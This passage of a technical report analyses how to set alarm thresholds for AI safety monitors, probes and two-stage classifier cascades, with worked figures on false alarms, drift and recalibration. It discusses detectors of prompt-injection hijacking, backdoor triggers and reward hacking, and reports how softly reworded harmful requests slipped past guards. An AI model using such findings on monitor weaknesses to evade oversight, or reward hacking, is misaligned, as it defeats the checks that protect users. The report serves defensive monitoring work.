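4. Reject combinations that produce missing verdicts, many tied scores or a sharp rise in false alarms on look-alikes.
5. Choose the combination with the highest recall. If several are about equal, take the weakest push.
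6. Run that combination and the unsteered detector on the test data, without further tuning, and compare both recall and false alarms.

The sweep should include several layers because a direction's effect can depend heavily on the layer. Aziz and colleagues removed their harm direction at one layer at a time and chose the layer where refusals of harmful prompts fell most, which was layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Removal had much less effect at layers outside the middle of each model. Their test takes little compute and can shorten the list of candidate layers, but it finds the layer with the most influence on refusals, which may not be the one that gives the best recall at a fixed false alarm rate.

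Morise chose a strength in a similar way to steps 4 and 5. Its task was to make a model ask a particular type of question, such as one about causes or evidence. Morise considered only settings with a writing score of at least 4.5 out of 5 for Llama, or 4.9 for Gemma, and chose the one with the highest share of correct question types. This rules out strengths that achieve the target by ruining the text. But the reported results are the best scores over all the settings tried, and Morise did not test the chosen setting separately, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

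When an operator picks the strength with the highest recall on a development set, that measured recall tends to be too high, and the error can be large when hazardous inputs are rare. If the set has 50 hazardous inputs and the true recall is 70%, the measured recall has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Suppose the operator tries eight strengths at each of five layers, and all 40 combinations have the same true recall. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest measured recall would be about 14 points above the true recall. The real bias would be smaller because all the combinations are tested on the same 50 inputs, but it could still exceed the benefit of steering.

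## Setting the alarm threshold when hazards are rare

The procedure for choosing a steering strength resets the alarm threshold each time so that the detector flags an allowed share of harmless inputs. That share should depend on how common hazards are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose that missing a hazardous input costs C_M, that a false alarm costs C_F, and that correct verdicts cost nothing. If an input has a probability p of being hazardous, leaving it alone costs p·C_M on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)·C_F. Flagging is cheaper when

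p/(1 − p) > C_F/C_M

Bayes' rule links p to the detector's score. With a base rate of π, the odds p/(1 − p) equal π/(1 − π) times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often hazardous inputs get that score than harmless ones do. The operator should therefore flag an input when

likelihood ratio > β, where β = ((1 − π)/π) × (C_F/C_M)

If harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and hazardous scores follow the same curve around d′, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score x is d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to ln β gives the threshold

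x = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two classes. Rare hazards make β large and raise the threshold above the midpoint, while more harmful misses lower it. The table shows the result for a detector with a d′ of 3 when 1 in 10,000 inputs is hazardous.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
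| 1 | 4.57 | 6% | 0.0002% | 2 |
| 100 | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 11,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 66,800 |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 99% | 23% | 232,000 |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the policy that minimizes expected loss lets 94 of every 100 hazards through. If a miss is 100,000 times worse, the best policy flags almost a quarter of harmless inputs, which an operator could tolerate only if flags trigger a second check that takes few resources.

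If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any input with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hazardous. Sandoval and Topcu's system reverses a "safe" verdict only if it estimates that the verdict has more than a one-half chance of being wrong. That cutoff is right only if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

Better separation also changes the best threshold. If steering raised d′ from 3 to 4 and a miss were as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold would rise from 2.27 to 2.58. Recall would rise from 77% to 92%, and the false alarm rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.5%. The total harm from both kinds of error per million inputs would fall from the equivalent of about 35,000 false alarms to about 13,000.

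### Taking the threshold from a benign pool

An operator may have only a rough idea of the base rate and of how much each kind of error matters, and the rule also depends on the tails of both score distributions. The usual practice is simpler and needs no hazardous examples. The operator chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, often 1% or 0.1%, runs the detector on a pool of benign inputs, and sets the threshold at the score that this share of the pool exceeds.

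Choosing a budget still means judging how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For the detector in the table, a 1% budget is the best choice if a miss is about as bad as 840 false alarms, and a 0.1% budget is best if it is about as bad as 85. If only one input in a million were hazardous, choosing the 0.1% budget would imply that a miss is about as bad as 8,500 false alarms.

One exact version of the rule appears in *RankShift* (2026), a method for detecting changes in databases. It counts how many of the n pool scores are at least as high as the new score and computes

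p = (1 + count)/(n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p is no larger than the false-alarm budget. With 10,000 harmless inputs in the pool and a budget of 0.1%, it flags an input if at most nine of them score at least as high. With fewer than 999 inputs in the pool, it could never raise an alarm at that budget. The chance of a false alarm stays within the budget on average if future harmless inputs are exchangeable with those in the pool, meaning that nothing about the scores depends on which group an input belongs to.

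Individual pools can differ a lot from the average, because about ten harmless inputs determine a 0.1% threshold in a pool of 10,000. If the threshold is the tenth-highest score, the true false alarm rate will lie between about 0.05% and 0.17% in 95% of pools, or 480 to 1,700 false alarms per million harmless inputs. For a detector with a d′ of 3, recall would range from 38% to 53% across that interval. An evaluation of steering could therefore find a difference of several points in recall that comes only from the choice of pool. Using the same pool with and without steering removes some of this noise, but some may remain because steering can change which inputs are in the top ten. A 1% threshold depends on about 100 inputs, so recall would range only from about 72% to 77%.

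A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use. If the true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Seeing none in 10,000 inputs therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million inputs. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested each of GAVEL's rules on 500 look-alikes, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a rate of 0.6%.

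Some operators need confidence that their own threshold stays within the false-alarm budget, not just that thresholds do so on average. The safest threshold a pool of harmless inputs can provide is its highest score, which limits how small the pool can be. For 95% confidence, the pool needs 299 inputs for a 1% false-alarm rate and about 3,000 for 0.1%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) warns that 150 normal images can't support a 1% target at that confidence. With 10,000 inputs and a 0.1% target, an operator who wants the same confidence would use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. On average, this leaves half the budget unused and, at a d′ of 3, lowers recall from about 46% to 39%.

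Another guarantee looks similar but is of little use for rare hazards. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that a threshold set at budget q on m safe examples has a false alarm rate of at most

q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

with probability 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 1.4 percentage points, fourteen times a 0.1% budget. Shrinking it to 0.1 points would take 1.8 million examples. The bound is loose because it holds for every possible threshold at once, whereas counting the highest scores concerns only the tail.

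All these numbers assume independent inputs. The industrial study advises treating images from the same batch or specimen as one unit. A pool of 10,000 messages from 500 users may likewise contain much less information than 10,000 independent messages would, if each user tends to send similar messages.

### Starting from a miss rate instead

An operator can also fix the share of hazards that the detector may miss and accept whatever false alarm rate results. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) did this for two image detectors. With a target of 5% missed fires, the detectors raised false alarms on 1.2–3.0% of images without fire or smoke. The false alarm rate rose quickly for stricter targets. Under a scoring rule that ignored small detections, a 1% target produced false alarms on 19.1% and 21.9% of such images. Some fires were visible only as a distant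 flame or a thin plume, and the threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch them.

This approach needs examples of the hazard, which the operator may not have if the hazard is rare. With 50 hazardous inputs, the threshold for a 5% miss rate depends on the two or three that score lowest. The operator also has to assume that future hazards won't be harder to recognise than the ones already collected.

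### Rare attacks on agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how precision changes as hazards become rare. The detectors search the record of a finished session for signs that a prompt injection has hijacked the agent. In eleven earlier evaluations that the paper audits, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test examples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

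The group trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions, and set each one's threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. The table gives the test results, and its last column extends the calculation to a rarer hazard.

| Detector reads | AUROC | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision, 2% attacked | Precision, 0.01% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
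| Ten behavioural features | 0.830 | 80% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.03% |
| Those features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.04% |
| Those features and the order of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.15% |
| Words in the full record | 0.999 | 76% | 0 of 825 | at least 77% | at least 2% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.879, the detector that combines behaviour with tool counts raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contain an attack. An analyst would have to review about 203 of every 1,000 sessions to find 15 of the 20 attacks.

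The word-based detector raised no false alarms, but 825 harmless sessions are too few to show that it would be precise at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Its success also appears to come from the benchmark's synthetic sessions, which follow different text templates for different categories. The detector learned to recognise these templates. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.520, and it flagged nothing at the same threshold.

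Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of what the benchmark calls hard negatives, which serve as look-alikes here. If a fraction m of harmless sessions are look-alikes, its false alarm rate is

(1 − m) × 11.8% + m × 38.7%

The test had 27% look-alikes, which gives the 19.2% in the table. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 11.7% with no look-alikes and 3.9% with only look-alikes. An author can triple the reported precision by changing only the harmless examples.

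The same calculation applies to probes that screen requests. Kramár and colleagues measured false alarm rates of 0.7% on short coding prompts and 6.7% on look-alikes. If one in ten harmless requests were a look-alike and the rest were short coding prompts, the overall rate would be 1.3%, and look-alikes would cause about half of the false alarms. A benign pool therefore needs roughly the same share of look-alikes as real traffic, and an operator should report the false alarm rate on look-alikes separately.

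Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for using a language model to judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it on AgentDojo with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both versions had an AUROC of about 0.93 and caught about 90% of hijacked sessions. But with the prompt's own decision rule, the Llama version flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 10% for the Llama version and 32% for the Claude version. The Claude version lost this advantage on AgentDrift, where it flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions and its precision would be 5%.

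### The same threshold on different traffic

A threshold's reliability depends on how closely the calibration pool matches the traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false alarm rate on a different set of harmless inputs. It notes that a detector calibrated on curated instructions may behave very differently with real users.

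The same threshold can produce different false-alarm rates even on two collections of real conversations. The seven monitors that Karne set to flag 1% of WildChat prompts flagged 2.0–3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another chatbot dataset, filtered in the same way. Raising the thresholds until the monitors flagged only 1% of the LMSYS prompts reduced the share of WildChat prompts they flagged to 0.2–0.5%.

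The stricter thresholds caused many more misses. Gemma refused 344 harmful requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording. The table shows how many of these each monitor failed to flag in a wording that Gemma answered.

| Monitor | 0.1% of WildChat flagged | 1% of WildChat flagged | 1% of LMSYS flagged | 10% of WildChat flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 258 | 39 |
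| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 162 | 270 | 108 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 330 | 85 |
| Attention probe | 337 | 259 | 328 | 93 |
| Latent Guard | 320 | 261 | 283 | 170 |
| Linear probe | 338 | 270 | 326 | 107 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 330 | 272 |

Calibrating the alarm threshold on LMSYS instead of WildChat raised Qwen3Guard's misses from 245 to 330 of 344 harmful requests, although the guard and the requests stayed the same. It also changed which monitor missed the fewest requests, from gpt-oss-safeguard to WildGuard.

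Karne doesn't explain why LMSYS prompts score higher. It may be because more of them are in English (79%, compared with 46% of the WildChat prompts) or because 28% of them contain markers where someone removed personal details. Some hazardous prompts may also have got through the filters. If 20 of the 10,000 "harmless" prompts were hazardous and scored highest, a 0.1% threshold would fall in the middle of their scores, and the detector would miss similar hazards in use. An operator can reduce this risk by reading the few dozen highest-scoring pool inputs before setting the threshold.

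It may also be impossible to match the false alarm budget exactly. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard cluster so close to 1 that its threshold for a 1% false alarm rate lies within 0.00000001 of the maximum, where numerical noise determines some verdicts. Between runs, 17–25% of requests changed verdict, so Karne took a majority vote over three runs. When he aimed for a 10% false alarm rate, the nearest he could get was 7.2%.

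A detector can still work when its scores shift. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It monitors an agreement score that drops when a trigger is present. The score's normal level differed between chat, mathematics, coding and news summaries, but inputs with triggers averaged far below the normal range in all four. News summaries were the hardest case, with an AUROC of 0.874. A threshold set on one kind of text would be wrong for another, but setting a new one on local traffic would restore the false alarm rate.

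Abbasi and colleagues found the same problem in a detector that turns each step of a session into a numerical summary of its text. They tested it on each of five domains, such as email and coding, after training it on the other four. Its AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of the domains. In the other two, the threshold was too high, and recall fell to 35% and 62%. An operator who knows which domain, language or application a request comes from can keep a separate benign pool and threshold for each, but each pool has to be large enough to set its own threshold.

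### Monitoring for drift

Traffic also changes after deployment. When hazards are very rare, nearly every alarm is false, so the share of inputs flagged is a good estimate of the false alarm rate. With 100,000 requests a day and a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator should see about 100 alarms a day, give or take 20. If the number doubles and stays there, harmless traffic has probably changed or an attack has begun, and the operator can find out which by reading a sample of the flagged requests.

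Counting alarms doesn't reveal the hazards a detector misses. To catch these, Sandoval and Topcu monitored how often their probes estimated that the classifier's verdict was wrong. They simulated attack campaigns from ten categories of harm that were absent from the probes' training data. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000 items, the share from the new category rose steadily from zero to 30%.

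The monitor detected the campaign in all 100 runs, but in the median run the campaign's share had already reached 11.5%. On the simulated schedule, about 400 campaign items would have arrived by then. A hazard that rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 requests to 1 in 1,000, would still be far below the level at which this monitor detected the campaign.

The first monitor also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without a campaign. A simpler monitor, which compares the distribution of the classifier's scores with an earlier distribution, raised none in those runs and also detected every campaign, at a median share of 13.4%. The first monitor detected campaigns earlier, but perhaps only because it was more easily triggered.

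The drift alarm also needs a threshold, and setting it involves the same sampling problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) set its threshold at the 97th percentile of 50 streams without drift, so the value depends on roughly the top two streams. The paper acknowledges that this makes the threshold noisy, and that real traffic comes in correlated bursts, such as several messages from one conversation.

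### Recalibrating after a change

The easiest response to drift is to reset the threshold using recent unlabelled traffic. This works fairly well as long as hazards are much rarer than the alarm budget. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, hazards can make up at most a tenth of the top 0.1% of scores, so they barely move the threshold. But if an attack raised the hazardous share to 2%, a threshold that always flags the top 0.1% could catch at most one hazard in twenty, and the operator would see a steady number of alarms throughout.

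Something similar happened when Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row. After each repair, their system added the new category to its baseline of normal traffic. In the longest sequence, attack material eventually made up more than half of that baseline. In two of the five sequences, a later campaign raised no alarm.

Recalibration also can't restore a detector's ranking of sessions once it has got worse. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from a new domain. For the detector that uses tool counts, this cut the false alarm rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, which is still too high to be usable. In a calculation with 2% of sessions attacked, the detector that reads the order of tools caught only 12–27% of attacks after the reset.

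Labels allow a fuller repair. In Sandoval and Topcu's main test, each alarm triggered an audit of 300 labelled items, with up to four attempts to retrain the probes. This brought recall and false alarms back to within five percentage points of their earlier levels in 79 of 100 cases. The audited items came from the traffic at the time of the alarm, which contained many attacks. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 300 would usually contain no hazards, and finding one would take 10,000 labels on average.

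### Choosing and testing a threshold on the same data

A threshold can look better than it is if it is tested on the same data used to choose it. Suppose someone sets the threshold just above the highest score in a pool of 1,000 harmless inputs. The false alarm rate measured on that pool is zero, but on average about 1 in 1,000 new harmless inputs will exceed the threshold, which means about 1,000 false alarms in a million requests.

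In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) measured this bias for a model that detects rare conditions in chest X-rays. They first chose and tested a separate threshold for each condition on the same 1,047 images. They then repeated the analysis, choosing each threshold on two-thirds of the images and testing it on the remaining third, in rotation. Across four conditions, recall and specificity (the share of negative images left unflagged) changed by at most 3.8 percentage points. The largest change was for the rarest condition, air in the abdominal cavity, which had only 27 positive images. Its recall fell from 89% to 85%, a difference of one patient.

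The group concludes that the bias had a negligible practical impact. That is reasonable for its thresholds, which flagged between 6% and 36% of negative images and so depended on dozens or hundreds of them. A threshold that flagged 0.1% of the same negative images would depend on one image.

Many papers report recall at the threshold that gives a 1% false alarm rate on the test data, which in effect means choosing the threshold on that data. The figure is useful for comparing two detectors on the same inputs, but an operator can't use it to predict the false alarm rate after setting a threshold on one sample and applying it to another.

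### Why steering needs a new threshold

A false-alarm guarantee calibrated on harmless inputs holds only if the detector keeps computing scores in the same way, as *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* states. Steering changes that computation. Even a small shift in harmless scores can greatly change the false-alarm rate at a strict threshold, because the tail of the bell curve falls off steeply. The table shows the effect when steering raises all harmless scores by a fraction of their standard deviation and the operator keeps the old threshold.

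| False alarm rate before steering | After a shift of 0.5 | After a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 0.33% |

A shift of one standard deviation multiplies false alarms by 9 at a 1% budget and by 33 at a 0.01% budget.

Resetting a guard's threshold to limit false alarms can reveal low recall. One of Karne's fine-tuned guards was trained on harmful requests and on harmless prompts built around harm words, but not on ordinary harmless prompts. It gave scores near 1 to 7–11% of ordinary WildChat prompts. Karne had to raise its threshold to 0.9995 to hold false alarms at 1%, and it then caught only 40% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. The version trained on ordinary harmless prompts in three wordings caught 89%.

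Security teams often have the same problem when they retrain their detectors, because each update changes what a score means. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) solves this by converting each score into the false alarm rate that a threshold at that score would have. An alarm rule set at 0.1% then keeps its meaning after an update. On one held-out sample, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the intended rate for rates from 10% down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at a rate of 0.01%, so a target of 100 false alarms per million would have produced between 93 and 107. An operator could treat each steering strength as an update and run the benign pool through the steered detector to build a new conversion. Berlin assumes that harmless traffic is fairly stable, but the difference between WildChat and LMSYS shows that this assumption isn't always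 safe.

Resetting the threshold corrects for a shift in the scores, but not for harmless inputs moving above hazardous ones among the highest scores. Zenity Labs' *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers* describes fine-tuning that pulls the activations of missed attacks towards those of detected ones, which is similar to steering but permanent. The fine-tuned classifier caught 1,826 of 1,841 attacks that it had missed before, and on other datasets it had the highest AUROC of the classifiers compared. But it also gave very high scores to some harmless inputs, and another classifier did better at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

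The post attributes this to poor calibration, but the threshold alone can't explain the difference because both classifiers were compared at the same false alarm rate. More harmless inputs must have scored as high as the attacks, which is possible even with a high AUROC. The post gives no recall figures at 0.1%, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Gated steering also requires a larger benign pool. Suppose the gate opens on 1% of harmless inputs and steering raises all their scores above the rest. A threshold set for a 0.1% false alarm rate then falls among the scores of inputs that opened the gate, and a pool of 10,000 contains only about 100 of them. If the gate later opens on 2% of harmless traffic, false alarms will roughly double even though the scores of steered inputs haven't changed, so the operator should track how often the gate opens as well as how often the detector raises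 an alarm.

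## Second checks on flagged inputs

False alarms do the least harm when a flag only sends an input to another check. Two-stage systems, also called cascades, use flags this way. A detector that needs little compute, usually a probe, scores every input. A slower model or a person examines only the inputs that the detector flags.

### A million requests through two stages

Suppose again that 100 of a million requests are hazardous, and that the first stage has 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. It passes on 95 hazardous requests and 49,995 harmless ones, 50,090 in all. If the second stage has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, it flags about 86 of the hazardous requests and 500 of the harmless ones.

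| System | Hazards caught | False alarms | Precision | Requests the second stage examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Second stage alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,000,000 |
| Both | 86 | 500 | 15% | 50,090 |

At one minute per flag, a person would need about 10 hours to review the final flags, compared with 835 hours for everything the first stage flags.

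This calculation assumes that the second stage's error rates hold for the requests the first stage flags. Those requests aren't a random sample, since the harmless ones probably resemble hazards. In the worst case, all 9,999 harmless requests that the second stage would flag if it checked every request are among the 49,995 harmless ones it receives. Its false alarm rate on them is then 20%, and the two stages together raise as many false alarms as the second stage alone.

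Recall depends less on the overlap. The system catches 85 hazards if the two stages miss different ones, and 90 if the second stage also misses the five that the first stage misses.

### What the developers' systems read

The cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini read activations from a middle layer while the model processes a prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from every layer and scores both the prompt and the answer while the model is still writing. Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which is a trial alongside the live service.

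*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, tested monitors that use little compute to detect prompts about biological weapons. The system wasn't deployed, and the researchers warn that nobody had yet tested the monitors against people trying to defeat them.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, built probes for the Japanese company Rakuten that use sparse-autoencoder features to detect personal data handled by AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that these probes carried over from synthetic to real data much better than other probes did, and performed about as well as language-model judges at far lower cost.

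Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers a different problem, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for instance by copying a solution from memory. Goodfire computed a difference-in-means direction from simple synthetic code examples, then looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One such passage is about how manufacturers may design computers to do well on speed tests. This supports Goodfire's view that the direction represents gaming a metric. However, the passage only describes gaming a metric, so a monitor based on this direction could raise false alarms on similar text.

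Reward hacking also isn't rare in Goodfire's tests. It occurred in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, so false alarms reduce precision far less than they would for a rare hazard.

Each of these systems computes a score from the activations without amplifying a feature or otherwise changing them. Goodfire proposes pausing training runs and fixing faulty tasks when its probes detect reward hacking, which doesn't require steering either.

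### Scoring long inputs

Averaging a probe's token scores works for short prompts but can hide a hazard in a long one. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a hazardous passage of 20 tokens averages 3. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the passage raises the average by 0.6, six times the average's standard deviation of 0.1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it raises the average by only 6% of the average's standard deviation.

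Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but the highest of 900,000 harmless scores is usually close to 5, so a hazardous token that scores 3 doesn't stand out. Averaging over each stretch of ten tokens and then taking the highest average works better, because the highest harmless average falls to about 1.5 while a stretch inside the hazardous passage still averages about 3.

Kramár and colleagues tested several rules on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. The table gives each probe's two error rates at its own threshold, and the d′ calculated from them.

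| How the probe combines scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.2 |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.2 |
| Highest single token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 4.1 |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 4.1 |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.5 |

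The group chose the ten-token version for further study. It flags far fewer harmless prompts than the highest-token version, but the two have almost the same d′, so most of that difference comes from the threshold. Training on long prompts gave the best separation here but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

The moving average in the table comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. After each token, it becomes half the new score plus half the previous average, so only the last few tokens affect it much. The probe's output is the highest value the average reaches.

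*Constitutional Classifiers++* also uses a moving average in operation, but trains its probe on averages over 16 tokens. Training has a further difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange. If a harmless opening leads to a dangerous answer in one exchange and a safe answer in another, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. The group therefore weights the training loss at position t by

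w_t = exp(z_t) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position, before conversion to a probability. Positions with low scores then count for little, and the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a large penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because one flag stops the rest of the answer.

### Thresholds and error rates

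Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error, in which the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts had ten times the weight of the miss rate. If 1 in 10,000 requests were an attack, one miss would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Input | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
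|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Short coding prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts | Flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short look-alikes | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Look-alikes over several turns | Flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |

Flash does better on ordinary prompts and catches more attacks that develop over several turns, but it flags about twice as many harmless look-alikes. If a first stage sends on mostly look-alikes, the second stage's false alarm rate on ordinary traffic will understate its false alarm rate on the inputs it receives.

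The group's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It treats inputs below the lower one as harmless, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. The upper threshold needs particular care when hazards are rare, because inputs above it never get a second check. If 0.1% of harmless inputs scored that high, they alone would cause about 1,000 false alarms per million requests.

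Anthropic's newer system has no such shortcut to a flag. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In the shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 500 requests per million. These figures are very close to those in the worked example. If 100 of every million requests were hazardous, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

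This 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured on production traffic for their own version of the earlier design. Their headline comparison, with 0.38% for the original system, suggests a much larger improvement. But that figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), was the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

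In a test on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, about 1.4% succeeded against the probe alone, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer was harmful and the probe never flagged it, so this rate may be lower than the probe's miss rate. The paper doesn't report an ordinary miss rate for the full system. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason to check its flags.

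### Do the stages make the same false alarms?

Two other systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* give a rough test of the assumption that the stages err independently. One used a single classifier, set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and refused 0.038% of production traffic. The other used a newer classifier, set to the same rate, but ran it only on the roughly 10% of traffic that a smaller classifier passed on. This second system refused 0.036% of production traffic.

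If the classifiers' errors were independent, the smaller one should have removed about nine in ten of the false alarms and left a refusal rate near 0.004%, but the rate hardly changed. The comparison isn't exact, because the two main classifiers came from different models and some refusals were presumably correct. Still, it suggests that the smaller classifier also flags nearly everything the larger one would refuse. If so, the smaller classifier saves computation but hardly reduces false alarms, and the 15% precision in the worked example is too optimistic for such a pair.

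Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some of their two-stage systems did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, even though the first stage could only remove flags. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors. With a lenient threshold, the first stage removes many more false alarms than correct detections.

### The cost of the second check

The average cost per input is

cost = c₁ + f·c₂

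where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. Hazardous inputs are too rare to matter. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give illustrative costs relative to running the answering model again, since the true figures are confidential. A probe with a moving average costs 0.1%. If it passes on 5% of inputs to a classifier as large as the answering model, the total is 5.1%, almost all of it for the second stage. In their tests, the best cascades cut costs more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

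The same formula explains most of the reduction in compute in the newer system. In the version with two classifiers, the smaller one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and ran on all traffic, while the larger one ran on 10%. Together they used about 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the smaller one accounted for 77% of that total. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe that uses negligible compute, and passing 5.5% of traffic to the larger one, reduces the total to 0.055. This is about an eighth of the earlier total, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

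A probe uses negligible computation compared with a separate classifier. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer. A classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Asking the model for a verdict

An operator can ask the answering model whether a request is dangerous instead of reading its activations with a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included this method in their comparisons. After the prompt, they added a question asking whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, and measured the probability that the model would answer yes.

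They also combined the two approaches by adding the question and training a probe on the activations at its last token. This probe detected harmful prompts about as well as the moving-average probe, which needed no question. Both did better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the answering model, and worse than one that used 9%. Adding the question brought little benefit in this test, and by the group's illustrative figures it took 3% as much compute as the answering model, thirty times as much as the moving average.

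The contrasting results of Wang and colleagues and of Laubrock suggest that a direct verdict can fail on different inputs from a probe, so it may still be a useful second check. The operator needs the probabilities behind the verdict, as well as its text, to adjust its threshold.

Steering might also correct a poor readout behind a direct verdict, whereas with a linear probe the operator can simply change the weights.

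### Lowering the first threshold instead of amplifying

An operator who worries that the first stage misses hazards can lower its threshold. The table extends the worked example, assuming that first-stage scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the second stage keeps its 90% recall and 1% false alarm rate.

| First-stage false alarm rate | First-stage recall | Requests passed on | Hazards finally caught | Final false alarms |
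|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 10,082 | 75 | 100 |
| 5% | 95% | 50,090 | 86 | 500 |
| 10% | 98% | 100,088 | 88 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 99% | 200,079 | 89 | 2,000 |

Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches 11 more hazards. Raising it further catches few more, because the second stage still misses a tenth of the hazards it receives.

Adding a vector before a linear probe would achieve no more than this. The probe and the answer depend on the same activations, so the vector would also change what the model writes unless the operator steered a separate copy.

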